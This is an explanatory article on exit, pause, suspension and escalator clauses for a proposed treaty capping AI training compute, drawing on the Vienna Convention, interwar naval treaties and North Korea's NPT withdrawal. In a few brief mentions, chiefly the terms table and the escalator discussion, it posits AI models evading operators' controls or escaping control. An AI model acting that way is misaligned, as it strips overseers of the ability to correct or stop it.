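# Pause and exit clauses in international agreements to limit AI training compute

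## What it means to pause, suspend or leave a compute agreement

An international agreement to limit AI training compute would be a treaty in which states promise to keep AI training below an agreed amount of computation. Training fits a model to data, and for the largest models it uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few companies make those chips, and the data centres that house them are large and use a lot of power, so governments can measure computation more easily than ideas or talent. Researchers who propose such a treaty hope to hold back the most capable systems until somebody knows how to control them. No such agreement was in force in late 2026, and most published proposals deal with the limits themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the mechanism for weakening or ending the limits "has received little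 attention", although any government would want to understand it before signing.

In a compute agreement, "pause" can mean that AI training stops because the agreement requires it, or that the agreement itself stops binding its members, in which case training may start again. Suppose a treaty allowed its members to "pause for ninety days in an emergency". The text would support either reading. A government would expect ninety days without training if an alarming model had caused the emergency, but it might expect ninety days without limits on training if a rival outside the treaty had caused it.

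### The terms

Using separate words removes the ambiguity. A *party* here is a state that has accepted the agreement's duties. The examples in the table assume that three parties, A, B and C, have an agreement that forbids any training run above 10^25 operations (explained below).

| Term | Meaning | Does the limit still bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | AI training stops for a time because the agreement requires it | Yes, and the pause adds to it | A model in B evades its operators' controls, and all three parties halt similar runs for six months |
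| Suspension | A party is free of its treaty duties for a time, while the treaty stays in existence | Not for that party, until the suspension ends | A discovers a hidden data centre in B and stops applying the limit until B admits inspectors |
| Withdrawal | One party leaves | Not for that party; usually yes for the rest | C announces its exit, waits out the required months and then trains as it likes |
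| Termination | The treaty ends for everyone | No | All three parties agree that the danger has passed and dissolve the agreement |
| Relaxation | The limit rises because an agreed condition has come true | Yes, at a higher level | A scientific panel approves a control method, and the limit moves to 10^26 |

"Suspending training" and "suspending the agreement" are close to opposites. A training pause needs a body with the authority to order it. A *pause order* is that body's decision, under the agreement, that a particular run or class of runs must stop. The agreement must also specify who can lift the order. If lifting it requires a unanimous vote, any single party can turn a six-month pause into an indefinite ban. If the order expires automatically, training can resume even if nobody has fixed the problem that prompted it.

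Withdrawal differs from termination only if enough parties remain to keep the agreement in force. A two-party agreement, such as one between the United States and China, would end when either state withdrew, because the other would have no one left to owe its duties to. Once one state announced its withdrawal, the agreement's protection would last only through the *notice period*, the time between the announcement and the withdrawal taking effect.

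Finke calls any condition that raises the limit a *relaxation condition*, and treats conditions that end the agreement for good as a subset, because a high enough limit amounts to no limit at all. That is right about how much training is permitted, but under a very high limit the parties still legally owe each other reports and inspections, and they keep a body that could lower the limit again. After termination, they would have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty to restore a limit.

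Three other devices from older treaties come up again below. An *extraordinary events clause* lets a state withdraw if it decides that events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. An *escalator clause* lets a state exceed a limit, without leaving the treaty, in response to what another state builds. *Snapback* automatically restores lifted restrictions unless a body votes to keep them lifted.

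### How a compute limit works

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations from start to finish. (FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip, is a different quantity, and the similar abbreviations cause endless confusion.) For a standard language model a developer can estimate the total in advance:

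C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 in the example above.

An inspector who cannot examine the model can get a similar figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the running time. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at peak in the 16-bit format common in training. If 10,000 of them run at 40 percent of peak, they pass 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

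A *threshold on a training run* restricts how chips are used, and compliance is hard to check from outside the building because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Drafters therefore pair it with a *limit on chip clusters*, which restricts or supervises the equipment itself. They measure clusters in *H100-equivalents*, the computing capacity of one H100, so that newer and older chips can be compared. At 40 percent of peak performance, a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to pass 10^25 FLOP. A government that wanted to cheat would first have to bring many more chips together, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing than a change of software. The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

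A state's *breakout time* is how long it would need to train a system above the limit after it stops complying. This includes the time to gather and connect chips as well as the training run. A state that already has 10,000 H100s in one hall for commercial use has a breakout time of weeks. It would take longer if the chips were sealed in small clusters, because the state would first have to move and connect them.

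The count also depends on which computation is treated as part of a training run. Developers usually train a large model on text and then train it again by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful answers. They can also use the output of one model to teach another. If a treaty counted each stage separately, a developer could stay below the threshold at every stage but use several times the permitted amount in total. If it counted everything that ever contributed to a model, the total might have to include years of earlier computation, some of it by other companies. Number formats raise a similar but smaller problem. Many chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so negotiators have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

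A cap on training compute does not pause AI development, even if everyone obeys it. Finke, who assumes such a cap throughout his paper, says this would be true even if the cap were below the compute developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every *h* months, then *t* months after signing, a training run at a fixed threshold C produces a system that would have required C × 2^(t/h) at signing. With a halving time of twelve months, assumed here for illustration, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would allow, after three years, a system that would originally have required 8 × 10^25 FLOP. With a halving time of eight months, the factor would be about 23 instead of 8.

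Nobody can know in advance how quickly the compute needed for a given ability would halve under a treaty, partly because the treaty would change the rate. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a limit low enough to cover those experiments would slow algorithmic progress. A limit that covered only the largest runs might lead more researchers to work on efficiency. To keep the ability allowed under the threshold constant, the parties would have to lower the threshold every year, which would bring ever smaller facilities under inspection. Breakout times also shrink, since a state that needs fewer operations needs fewer chips or less time. A notice period that gave the other parties ample warning in the first year could be too short in the fourth.

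### The default rules for exit and suspension

When a treaty leaves a question about exit open, the answer comes from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The convention entered into force in January 1980, and the United Nations counts 119 parties to it. China joined in 1997, and Russia is a party through the Soviet Union's accession in 1986. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified, so the convention as such would not govern a compute treaty between the United States and China.

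Much of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would still apply to states that have not joined it, because customary law binds them too. The submission that sent the convention to the U.S. Senate, before it was in force, described it as the recognised "authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice". In a 1997 ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice treated the convention's articles on breach and changed circumstances as in many respects a statement of customary law. It is less settled whether the exact time periods in the convention bind a state that has not joined, which is one reason for a compute treaty to state its own.

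Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave a treaty, or the parties may end it, either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all parties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. If a compute agreement had no exit clause, a state that wanted to leave could argue that arms treaties almost always permit withdrawal, so this one must too. Its opponents could answer that negotiators who knew this and still omitted the clause did so deliberately. A one-sentence withdrawal clause would avoid this dispute and also displace the twelve-month rule, which applies only where the treaty has no such clause.

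**Suspension.** Article 57 allows suspension on the same two grounds, the treaty's own terms or everyone's consent. Under Article 58, two or more parties to a multilateral treaty may also suspend some of its provisions among themselves after notifying the others. If the treaty doesn't provide for this, they may do it only if the treaty doesn't forbid it, the other parties' rights and duties remain intact, and the suspension is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The United States and China could perhaps use Article 58 to suspend a schedule of mutual visits. They could hardly use it to lift the compute limit between themselves, because the other parties would have signed the treaty to restrain those two. Neither article lets a state suspend a treaty just because it wants to, but states have done so. Russia suspended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in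 2023.

**Breach.** A single state acting alone has its best ground in Article 60. A *material breach* is a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty the injured side may then suspend or terminate. In a larger treaty the possibilities are narrower:

- All the other parties, if unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either toward the violator alone or for everyone.
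- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position with respect to its further duties.

A compute limit needs the last of these, because a state cannot exceed the limit toward the violator alone. The same training run would break its promise to every other party. Disarmament treaties have the same character, and the lawyers who prepared the article had them in mind. It is still unclear which violations count as essential. A secret run at a hundred times the limit surely does. A run 10 percent over the limit, or a week's delay in admitting an inspector, may or may not, and each government would judge for itself unless the treaty listed the cases.

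**Changed circumstances.** Article 62 permits withdrawal or suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that the most likely case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than its members. This argument would probably fail, because anyone negotiating a compute limit would consider outsiders, and Finke also assumes that some will exist, so the change would almost certainly have been foreseen. Leaving because algorithms had become faster would be hard to justify for the same reason. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea from Hungary, finding among other things that advances in environmental knowledge had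 not been completely unforeseen. A state that wants protection against outsiders therefore needs an express clause.

Article 65 requires a state that relies on breach or changed circumstances to notify the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, and then to wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If another party objects, they must seek a settlement through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. Article 66 adds a conciliation procedure for most such disputes, but its findings are not binding, and both China and the Soviet Union joined with reservations to that article. The 10,000-chip run described above could finish three times in three months, so the injured party would plead special urgency, which the convention does not define.

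Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. This leaves time for diplomacy, but it also makes a notice an easy way to apply pressure. A state could announce its exit, take the announcement back a day before the notice period ends, and renew it a year later. A compute treaty should specify whether the full period must then run again, because Article 68 does not.

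When a state withdraws from a treaty or the treaty is terminated, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases the state from further performance but preserves any right, obligation or legal situation that arose from carrying out the treaty before then. A state that trained a prohibited model in March and withdrew in June is still responsible for that breach. It is less certain whether continuing duties, such as confidentiality, survive. Inspectors will have learned trade secrets and the location of sensitive sites, and a former party might argue that keeping them confidential was part of the performance it no longer owes. Drafters can prevent this by listing the duties that continue after withdrawal or termination.

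Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states that suspend a treaty between themselves are released from its duties to each other during the suspension, but they must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. This is manageable for a limit on missiles, because a state can dismantle any it built during the suspension while others watch. Deleting a trained model is harder to verify, because the model is a file and copies are easy to hide. One government could argue that the suspension allowed it to train above the limit, and another that doing so obstructed resumption, because the limit has little left to prevent once the model exists. The convention does not resolve this dispute, so a suspension clause in a compute treaty has to specify what happens to models trained during a suspension.

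### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent would matter most, were discussing AI incidents and testing, not limits on training. Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that they would hold a formal dialogue (*China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, South China Morning Post, 2026). The mood did not favor restraint. In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (quoted in Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

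Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington. According to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced in its fact sheet on the summit a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious incidents. The dialogue's name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It was to meet again by November. Berkowitz added that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

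Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested which incidents might trigger a report between the United States and China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such events, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because the United States leads and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A pause order would need the same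 reporting rules and thresholds as an incident channel, but both governments would have to do much more after receiving a report.

Bessent described the plan on 10 November in remarks prepared for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to set up the direct channel and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Testing before release happens after training, so this agenda would not limit the size of training runs even if it fully succeeded.

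Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that the written statements released after the talks did not contain this agreement. The omission matters legally because the Vienna Convention covers only written agreements between states. An oral understanding may still carry legal weight, but the convention's own rules on notice, suspension and breach do not apply to it.

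The United States openly refused to slow AI development. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not allow it, though he called AI almost completely good and said it needed watching. Yassamin Ansari, an opposition Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress that month to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Xi spoke more warmly of cooperation, urging the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua. His reported remarks neither endorsed nor ruled out a limit on training, and neither leader publicly proposed one in Shenzhen. Details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, and the two presidents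 expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

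## Fixed terms and escalator clauses: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

Between the world wars the leading naval powers limited their battleships by treaty while guns, engines and armour kept improving. They set the limits in tons and inches, much as a compute treaty would set them in operations, because these were easier to agree on than fighting power. The treaty of 1922 let any party end it for everyone on two years' notice. The treaties of 1930 and 1936 had fixed end dates and no withdrawal clause. Instead, they gave their parties rights to exceed the limits.

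### The Washington treaty and its end date

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limited the total tonnage of each fleet's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers): 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches in calibre. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage totals. Smaller warships could displace up to 10,000 tons each and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a navy could build. A compute treaty that limited the size of each training run but not the number of runs would leave a similar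 gap.

Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". A party whose security had changed could also call a conference, but it needed the others' agreement to amend anything. Eight years would be far too long for a compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every twelve months, as in the earlier illustration, a fixed threshold would after eight years allow a system that would have needed 256 times the threshold at signing.

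After notifying the others, a party at war could suspend most of its duties until the fighting ended. Even then, it could not turn ships marked for scrapping back into warships or take over warships that its yards were building for other states. The drafters picked out the steps that would be hardest to reverse or most tempting in an emergency. A compute treaty could likewise forbid breaking the seals on stored chips even during a suspension.

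Article XXIII of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. (Finke writes of a 24-year period, but this date was less than fifteen years after signature.) A party could end the treaty on that date by giving notice two years before. Otherwise, the treaty continued until two years after a party gave notice. The party did not have to give reasons, as it would under an extraordinary events clause. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, which then had to meet in conference within a year of the notice. Italy, with a third of the American tonnage, had the same power to end the treaty as the United States.

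### Japan's notice and the two years after it

Japan used that power because it wanted parity with the United States and Britain, and the treaty held it to 60 percent of their capital ship tonnage. Since the others would not agree to change the ratio, Japan could lawfully escape it only by ending the treaty. It gave notice in the last days of December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest date allowed. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected the notice. The 1930 London treaty, discussed below, would expire on the same day under its own terms, except for its rules on submarine warfare, which had no end date.

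The required conference opened on 9 December 1935, about three weeks before the deadline, and closed on 26 March 1936, according to the US State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan walked out in January. Britain had once wanted to cut the maximum size of a battleship to 25,000 tons, but *Time* reported that it gave this up when Italy was already building two 35,000-ton ships and France was planning two more. The United States, France, and Britain with several of its dominions signed a new treaty that limited the size and guns of individual ships but dropped the totals for whole fleets.

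The 1930 treaty barred the United States, Britain and Japan from starting new battleships before 1937, but not from designing them, and all three prepared to build more. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, Britain formally approved a schedule in January 1936, during the conference, to start ten new battleships by 1940–41. Japan was designing the *Yamato*, which would be the largest battleship ever built. Under a compute treaty with the same rule, governments and companies could spend the notice period securing land, electricity and chips, and start training on the day it ended.

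The clear merit of ending the treaty for everyone was that Japan could not build above the limits while its rivals remained bound by them. Japan also lost the treaty's freeze on new American and British bases in much of the western Pacific. Neither consequence deterred Japan. The other four members lost a treaty that they might have kept among themselves, and some of them negotiated a weaker replacement. In a compute treaty with thirty members, the rule would be reckless, since the least important member could leave and release the two most important members from their limits. It makes more sense if only the exit of a state with a large share of the world's chips ends the treaty for everyone.

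### How the escalators worked

The treaty signed in London in April 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended limits on total tonnage to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty, but this part of it (Part III) bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. Britain therefore had to accept fixed numbers while two European fleets remained free to grow. Article 21 was its protection, and it worked in this order:

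1. A state outside Part III builds new warships, and a party decides that this materially affects its own security. The party is the only judge of that, and the outsider need not have exceeded any limit.
2. The party notifies the other two, specifying how much it will add, in which category of ship, and why. It may then go ahead at once.
3. The other two may each make a proportionate increase in the same category.
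4. All three discuss the situation through diplomatic channels.

So if French submarines led Britain to add 10 percent to its destroyers, the United States and Japan could each add 10 percent as well, though neither had any quarrel with France. The proportions between the three would stay the same, but the total would rise. The wording also left unclear whether the United States could respond to additional British light cruisers by adding heavy ones. The US Navy secretary thought it could, but a leading admiral and a senator who had helped negotiate the treaty disagreed, and the governments never settled the question.

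In 1936, Britain wanted to keep more destroyers than its limit allowed and hoped to arrange this by friendly negotiation. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* shows that the United States preferred Britain to invoke Article 21, and reserved the right to keep a proportionate excess itself. The heading of the US State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom* records that all three parties then kept extra tonnage under Article 21 and a provision on transfers between categories. They included Japan, which had already given notice to terminate the Washington treaty.

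The 1936 treaty was to last until the end of 1942. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains four separate releases for peacetime:

| Provision | What triggers it | What it permits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, battleship guns | Any party to the 1922 treaty fails to accept a 14-inch maximum by 1 April 1937 at the latest | The maximum becomes 16 inches for everyone | None; the change is automatic |
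| Article 6, cruisers | A party decides that another state's cruiser building materially affects its security | That party, and then every other, may build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons | The usual four months' notice of new ships |
| Article 25, size and guns | A state outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a battleship, carrier or submarine above the limits | Each party may exceed the limits as far as it considers necessary, until the treaty ends | Three months of consultation |
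| Article 26, other changes | Any other change of circumstances materially affects a party's security | Parties may change their building programmes for the current year, within the limits | Three months of consultation |

Article 25 of the 1936 treaty had a stricter trigger than the 1930 clause, because it applied only if a country outside the treaty had broken a specific limit, but it restricted the response less. A party had to state exactly how far it proposed to depart from the treaty, and the parties had to try to keep all departures to a minimum. If they failed to agree, however, departures did not have to be proportionate or stay under any upper bound. Parties still had to send each other the details of every ship before laying its keel.

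### Guns in 1937, tonnage in 1938

The gun rule took effect first. Japan did not accept the 14-inch maximum, so the limit rose to 16 inches in April 1937, a few months before the treaty itself came into force. By then Britain had committed its new *King George V* class to 14-inch guns because it wanted to start building at the start of 1937. The United States had waited and was able to change its *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns, so Britain got the weaker ships because it had planned early around the stricter limit. AI developers also buy chips and book power well in advance, and a compute threshold that might rise on a known date would give them a reason to wait until then.

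Battleship tonnage was more difficult because Article 25 required an actual ship above the 35,000-ton limit, and nobody could prove that one existed. The United States and its partners suspected that Japan was building above the limit, and in February 1938 they asked about its plans. Japan refused on 12 February to reveal them, according to ibiblio's chronology *Events Leading Up to World War II*.

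*Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* describes a disagreement among officials in Washington. The Navy wanted to escalate alone, under Article 25, for every type of ship. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the London conference, wanted to act together with Britain and only for the types that the United States would actually build. He thought the country should not lead the way in destroying a kind of limit it had helped to invent. He also doubted that the government could certify a Japanese violation, and preferred Article 26. Article 26 was legally safer, but it released countries only from their annual building programmes, and the Navy wanted bigger ships.

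The secretary of state shared the doubt. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits. Within weeks he accepted the use of Article 25 anyway. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed to argue that the parties had no alternative but to accept the reports they had received, because Japan had stayed silent. The British note invoking the clause made the same argument, according to *Navy Strength*, a contemporary press report in Papers Past. The suspicion was correct, as Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns.

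Consultation began in London on 12 April. The United States wanted no new maximum. Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the French feared a building race among the continental navies, perhaps spreading to smaller ships. The British had naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union that obliged them to announce a definite programme, and they argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. In early May Hull conceded a limit of 45,000 tons, which he called the lowest possible figure, and agreed to keep the 16-inch maximum for guns. When the British pressed for a lower tonnage, Hull told his ambassador to offer them a choice between those limits and no limits for any power.

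On 30 June, as the three months ran out, the United States, Britain and France signed a protocol raising the limit by 29 percent, from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the British navy minister, told the House of Commons that the new limit was higher than his government had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said that for the present it would build nothing above 40,000 tons and hoped the other European powers would do the same. According to Papers Past's *Capital Ships*, France intended to stay at 35,000 tons unless a European state other than Britain went higher.

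### Whether the escalator preserved the limit

The escalator kept the parties together. None of the three denounced the treaty in 1938, and they still had to give each other details of their ships. Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain on the same day. The UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) lists Italy's accession that December, so the higher limit attracted a power that had refused to sign in 1936.

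The new limit was much less useful as a restraint. The United States, the party that wanted the largest ships, had chosen 45,000 tons after studying its own needs, so the limit allowed the ships it wanted. The limit did not restrain Japan, which was building much larger ships. War began in Europe fourteen months later, which left little time to test the arrangement, and a party at war could suspend any or all of its obligations.

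Historians disagree about the treaty system as a whole. Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, dates its end to 1936, which would mean that the 1938 protocol adjusted a system that had already failed. The treaties' defenders argue that without them, Congress would probably never have paid for the large American building programme of 1916, and Japan would have built past the ratio that the treaty fixed. Most American naval officers condemned the 1930 limits, yet those limits left the United States room to expand a neglected fleet while holding Britain back. These points make a reasonable case for the numerical limits but a weaker one for the escalator clause, which saved the treaty in 1938 by giving up most of the restraint that the tonnage limit had imposed.

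### An escalator for training compute

Suppose a compute agreement bars its parties from training above 10^25 FLOP, and a state outside the agreement trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under an escalator clause, a party would notify the others, they would consult for a set time, and the limit would then rise for all parties. Finke proposes a right to withdraw for a similar case, in which an outsider collects enough chips to train at the limit. An escalator would let the parties respond to the same threat while keeping their inspections and reports.

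The wording of Article 25 would be a poor model for deciding how far to raise the limit. If one powerful party insisted on 10^26, the others would face the choice that Britain faced in May 1938. A clause could instead cap the new limit at the size of the outsider's largest known run, if someone could estimate it. That may be harder than estimating the size of a battleship, which spends years in a dockyard, and even for battleships the evidence fell short. The parties could presume that an outsider has exceeded the limit if it refuses to answer questions, as the naval treaty's parties did in 1938. But an outsider has no duty to answer, so any party that wanted a higher limit could trigger the clause by asking a question it expected the outsider to refuse.

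The comparison with the naval treaties is weakest on the purpose of the limit. A foreign battleship threatened a navy because it belonged to another country, and building one to match restored the balance. If governments limit training because a sufficiently capable system might escape anyone's control, building a second such system adds to the danger. An escalator clause therefore suits a compute agreement whose members mainly fear falling behind. If they mainly fear the technology itself, they would do better to spend the consultation period trying to persuade the outsider to stop.

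Negotiators would also have to decide whether a limit raised in response to an outsider's training should later come down. Departures under Article 25 lasted for the rest of the treaty's term. A compute clause could restore the old threshold once the outsider joins or stops training, but the models trained in the meantime would still exist.

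## Leaving because of "extraordinary events": North Korea and the ABM Treaty

The naval escalators let a state exceed a limit and remain a member. Since 1963 most arms treaties have instead kept the limit fixed but let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The MIRI draft for AI borrows this formula. North Korea invoked such a clause in 2003 to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and the other members never settled whether or when it left. The United States invoked one in 2001 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Russia called that a mistake but accepted that the treaty was over.

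### Article X, phrase by phrase

The NPT, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states, forbids all its other members to acquire nuclear weapons, and requires those members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article X.1 gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", subject to conditions (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

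A party may leave if it "decides" that the events have done the required harm, so the withdrawing state judges its own case. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, concluded that a state's right to withdraw does not depend on whether its allegations are objectively true. Customary law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the NPT assigns nobody to check. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who had helped negotiate the treaty, one for each superpower, read the clause more strictly in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. They argue that a state must send its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council so that the recipients can judge them. Their inference is fair, but Article X attaches no consequence to an unfavourable judgment.

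The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", a phrase that comes from the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests above ground. Britain and the United States had first drafted a list of specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and tests by an outsider that endangered a member's security. They were thinking of China, which was about to test and would not join. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any state could drop obligations that threatened its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. They compromised on the vague phrase. At least on paper, it rules out leaving the NPT over a trade dispute. Negotiators of a compute treaty might also prefer a vague phrase to naming the outsider they worry about, but it would then be just as hard to say which events the phrase covers.

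The phrase "supreme interests" limits withdrawal to grave matters. A threat to national survival would qualify, but higher costs or a lost export market hardly would. The interests must also be those "of its country", which suggests that danger to an ally is not enough. But the leaving state decides whether it has met this standard, too.

A withdrawing party must give notice "three months in advance" to all other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of the events. The 1963 treaty required neither the statement nor the notice to the Council. Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in withdrawals from treaties. The Soviet delegate replied that the Council's members should hear the reasons from the departing state itself, and that this would help the Council do its job. The Council's power to respond comes from the UN Charter, which lets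 it act against a threat to the peace if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto.

Article X does not require a state to be obeying the treaty when it leaves, or to give anything back. Inspections also end with membership. Kirgis notes that North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA was to last only as long as the country belonged to the NPT. A compute treaty could keep inspections going after a state leaves by putting them in a separate agreement with its own, later end date.

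### The notice that stopped with a day left

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear assistance. It accepted inspections only in 1992, and the inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal, citing an American military exercise with South Korea and the inspectors' alleged lack of impartiality. It offered no inspections during the notice period, although the treaty still bound it.

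China would not support a Security Council order, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. The United States opened talks, and on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea agreed to suspend it for as long as it considered necessary.

North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003), says the country then had a "unique status". It would accept visits to maintain the IAEA's monitoring equipment, such as by replacing tapes and batteries, but not full inspections. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the IAEA, called this status "legally untenable", and the agency's members insisted that the inspection agreement still applied in full (Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003)). But the status got some practical support from the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its reactors in return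 for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. As KCNA describes the deal, full inspections would resume only after a significant part of the new reactors had arrived.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme. Fuel deliveries stopped and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal" (Acronym Institute, *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*). It argued that only one day of the notice period remained, because the rest had passed in 1993. The Council's president received the letter that morning and told reporters that members would consult on it sometime the following week, when by North Korea's count the withdrawal would already have taken effect (UN News, *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal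 from nuclear arms accord* (2003)).

### Three legal questions that nobody answered

**Can a state suspend its notice?** Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but does not mention suspending one. North Korea could argue that a state free to revoke its notice must also be free to take the milder step of suspending it, and that the United States had agreed to the word "suspend" in 1993. The better argument is that the three months exist to give other governments time to respond, and they get no such time if a state can rely on a ten-year-old notice. ElBaradei said in January 2003 that a withdrawal needed the full three months. Under a compute treaty, a state that had suspended its notice could leave whenever it chose and start a prohibited training run the next day.

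Bunn and Timerbaev think North Korea's statement of reasons was inadequate, because the military exercise was one of many and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also doubt that bias among inspectors, even if real, concerned the treaty's subject matter. By 2003 North Korea had graver complaints, including its place in President George W. Bush's "axis of evil" and a claim that the United States had made it a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. But its old notice covered only the old reasons, so relying on the new ones required a new three months' notice. This is a strong objection to leaving on 11 January, but a weaker one to leaving in April, when three months had passed since the new letter. KCNA paraphrased Article X without the requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject, which made the test easier to meet.

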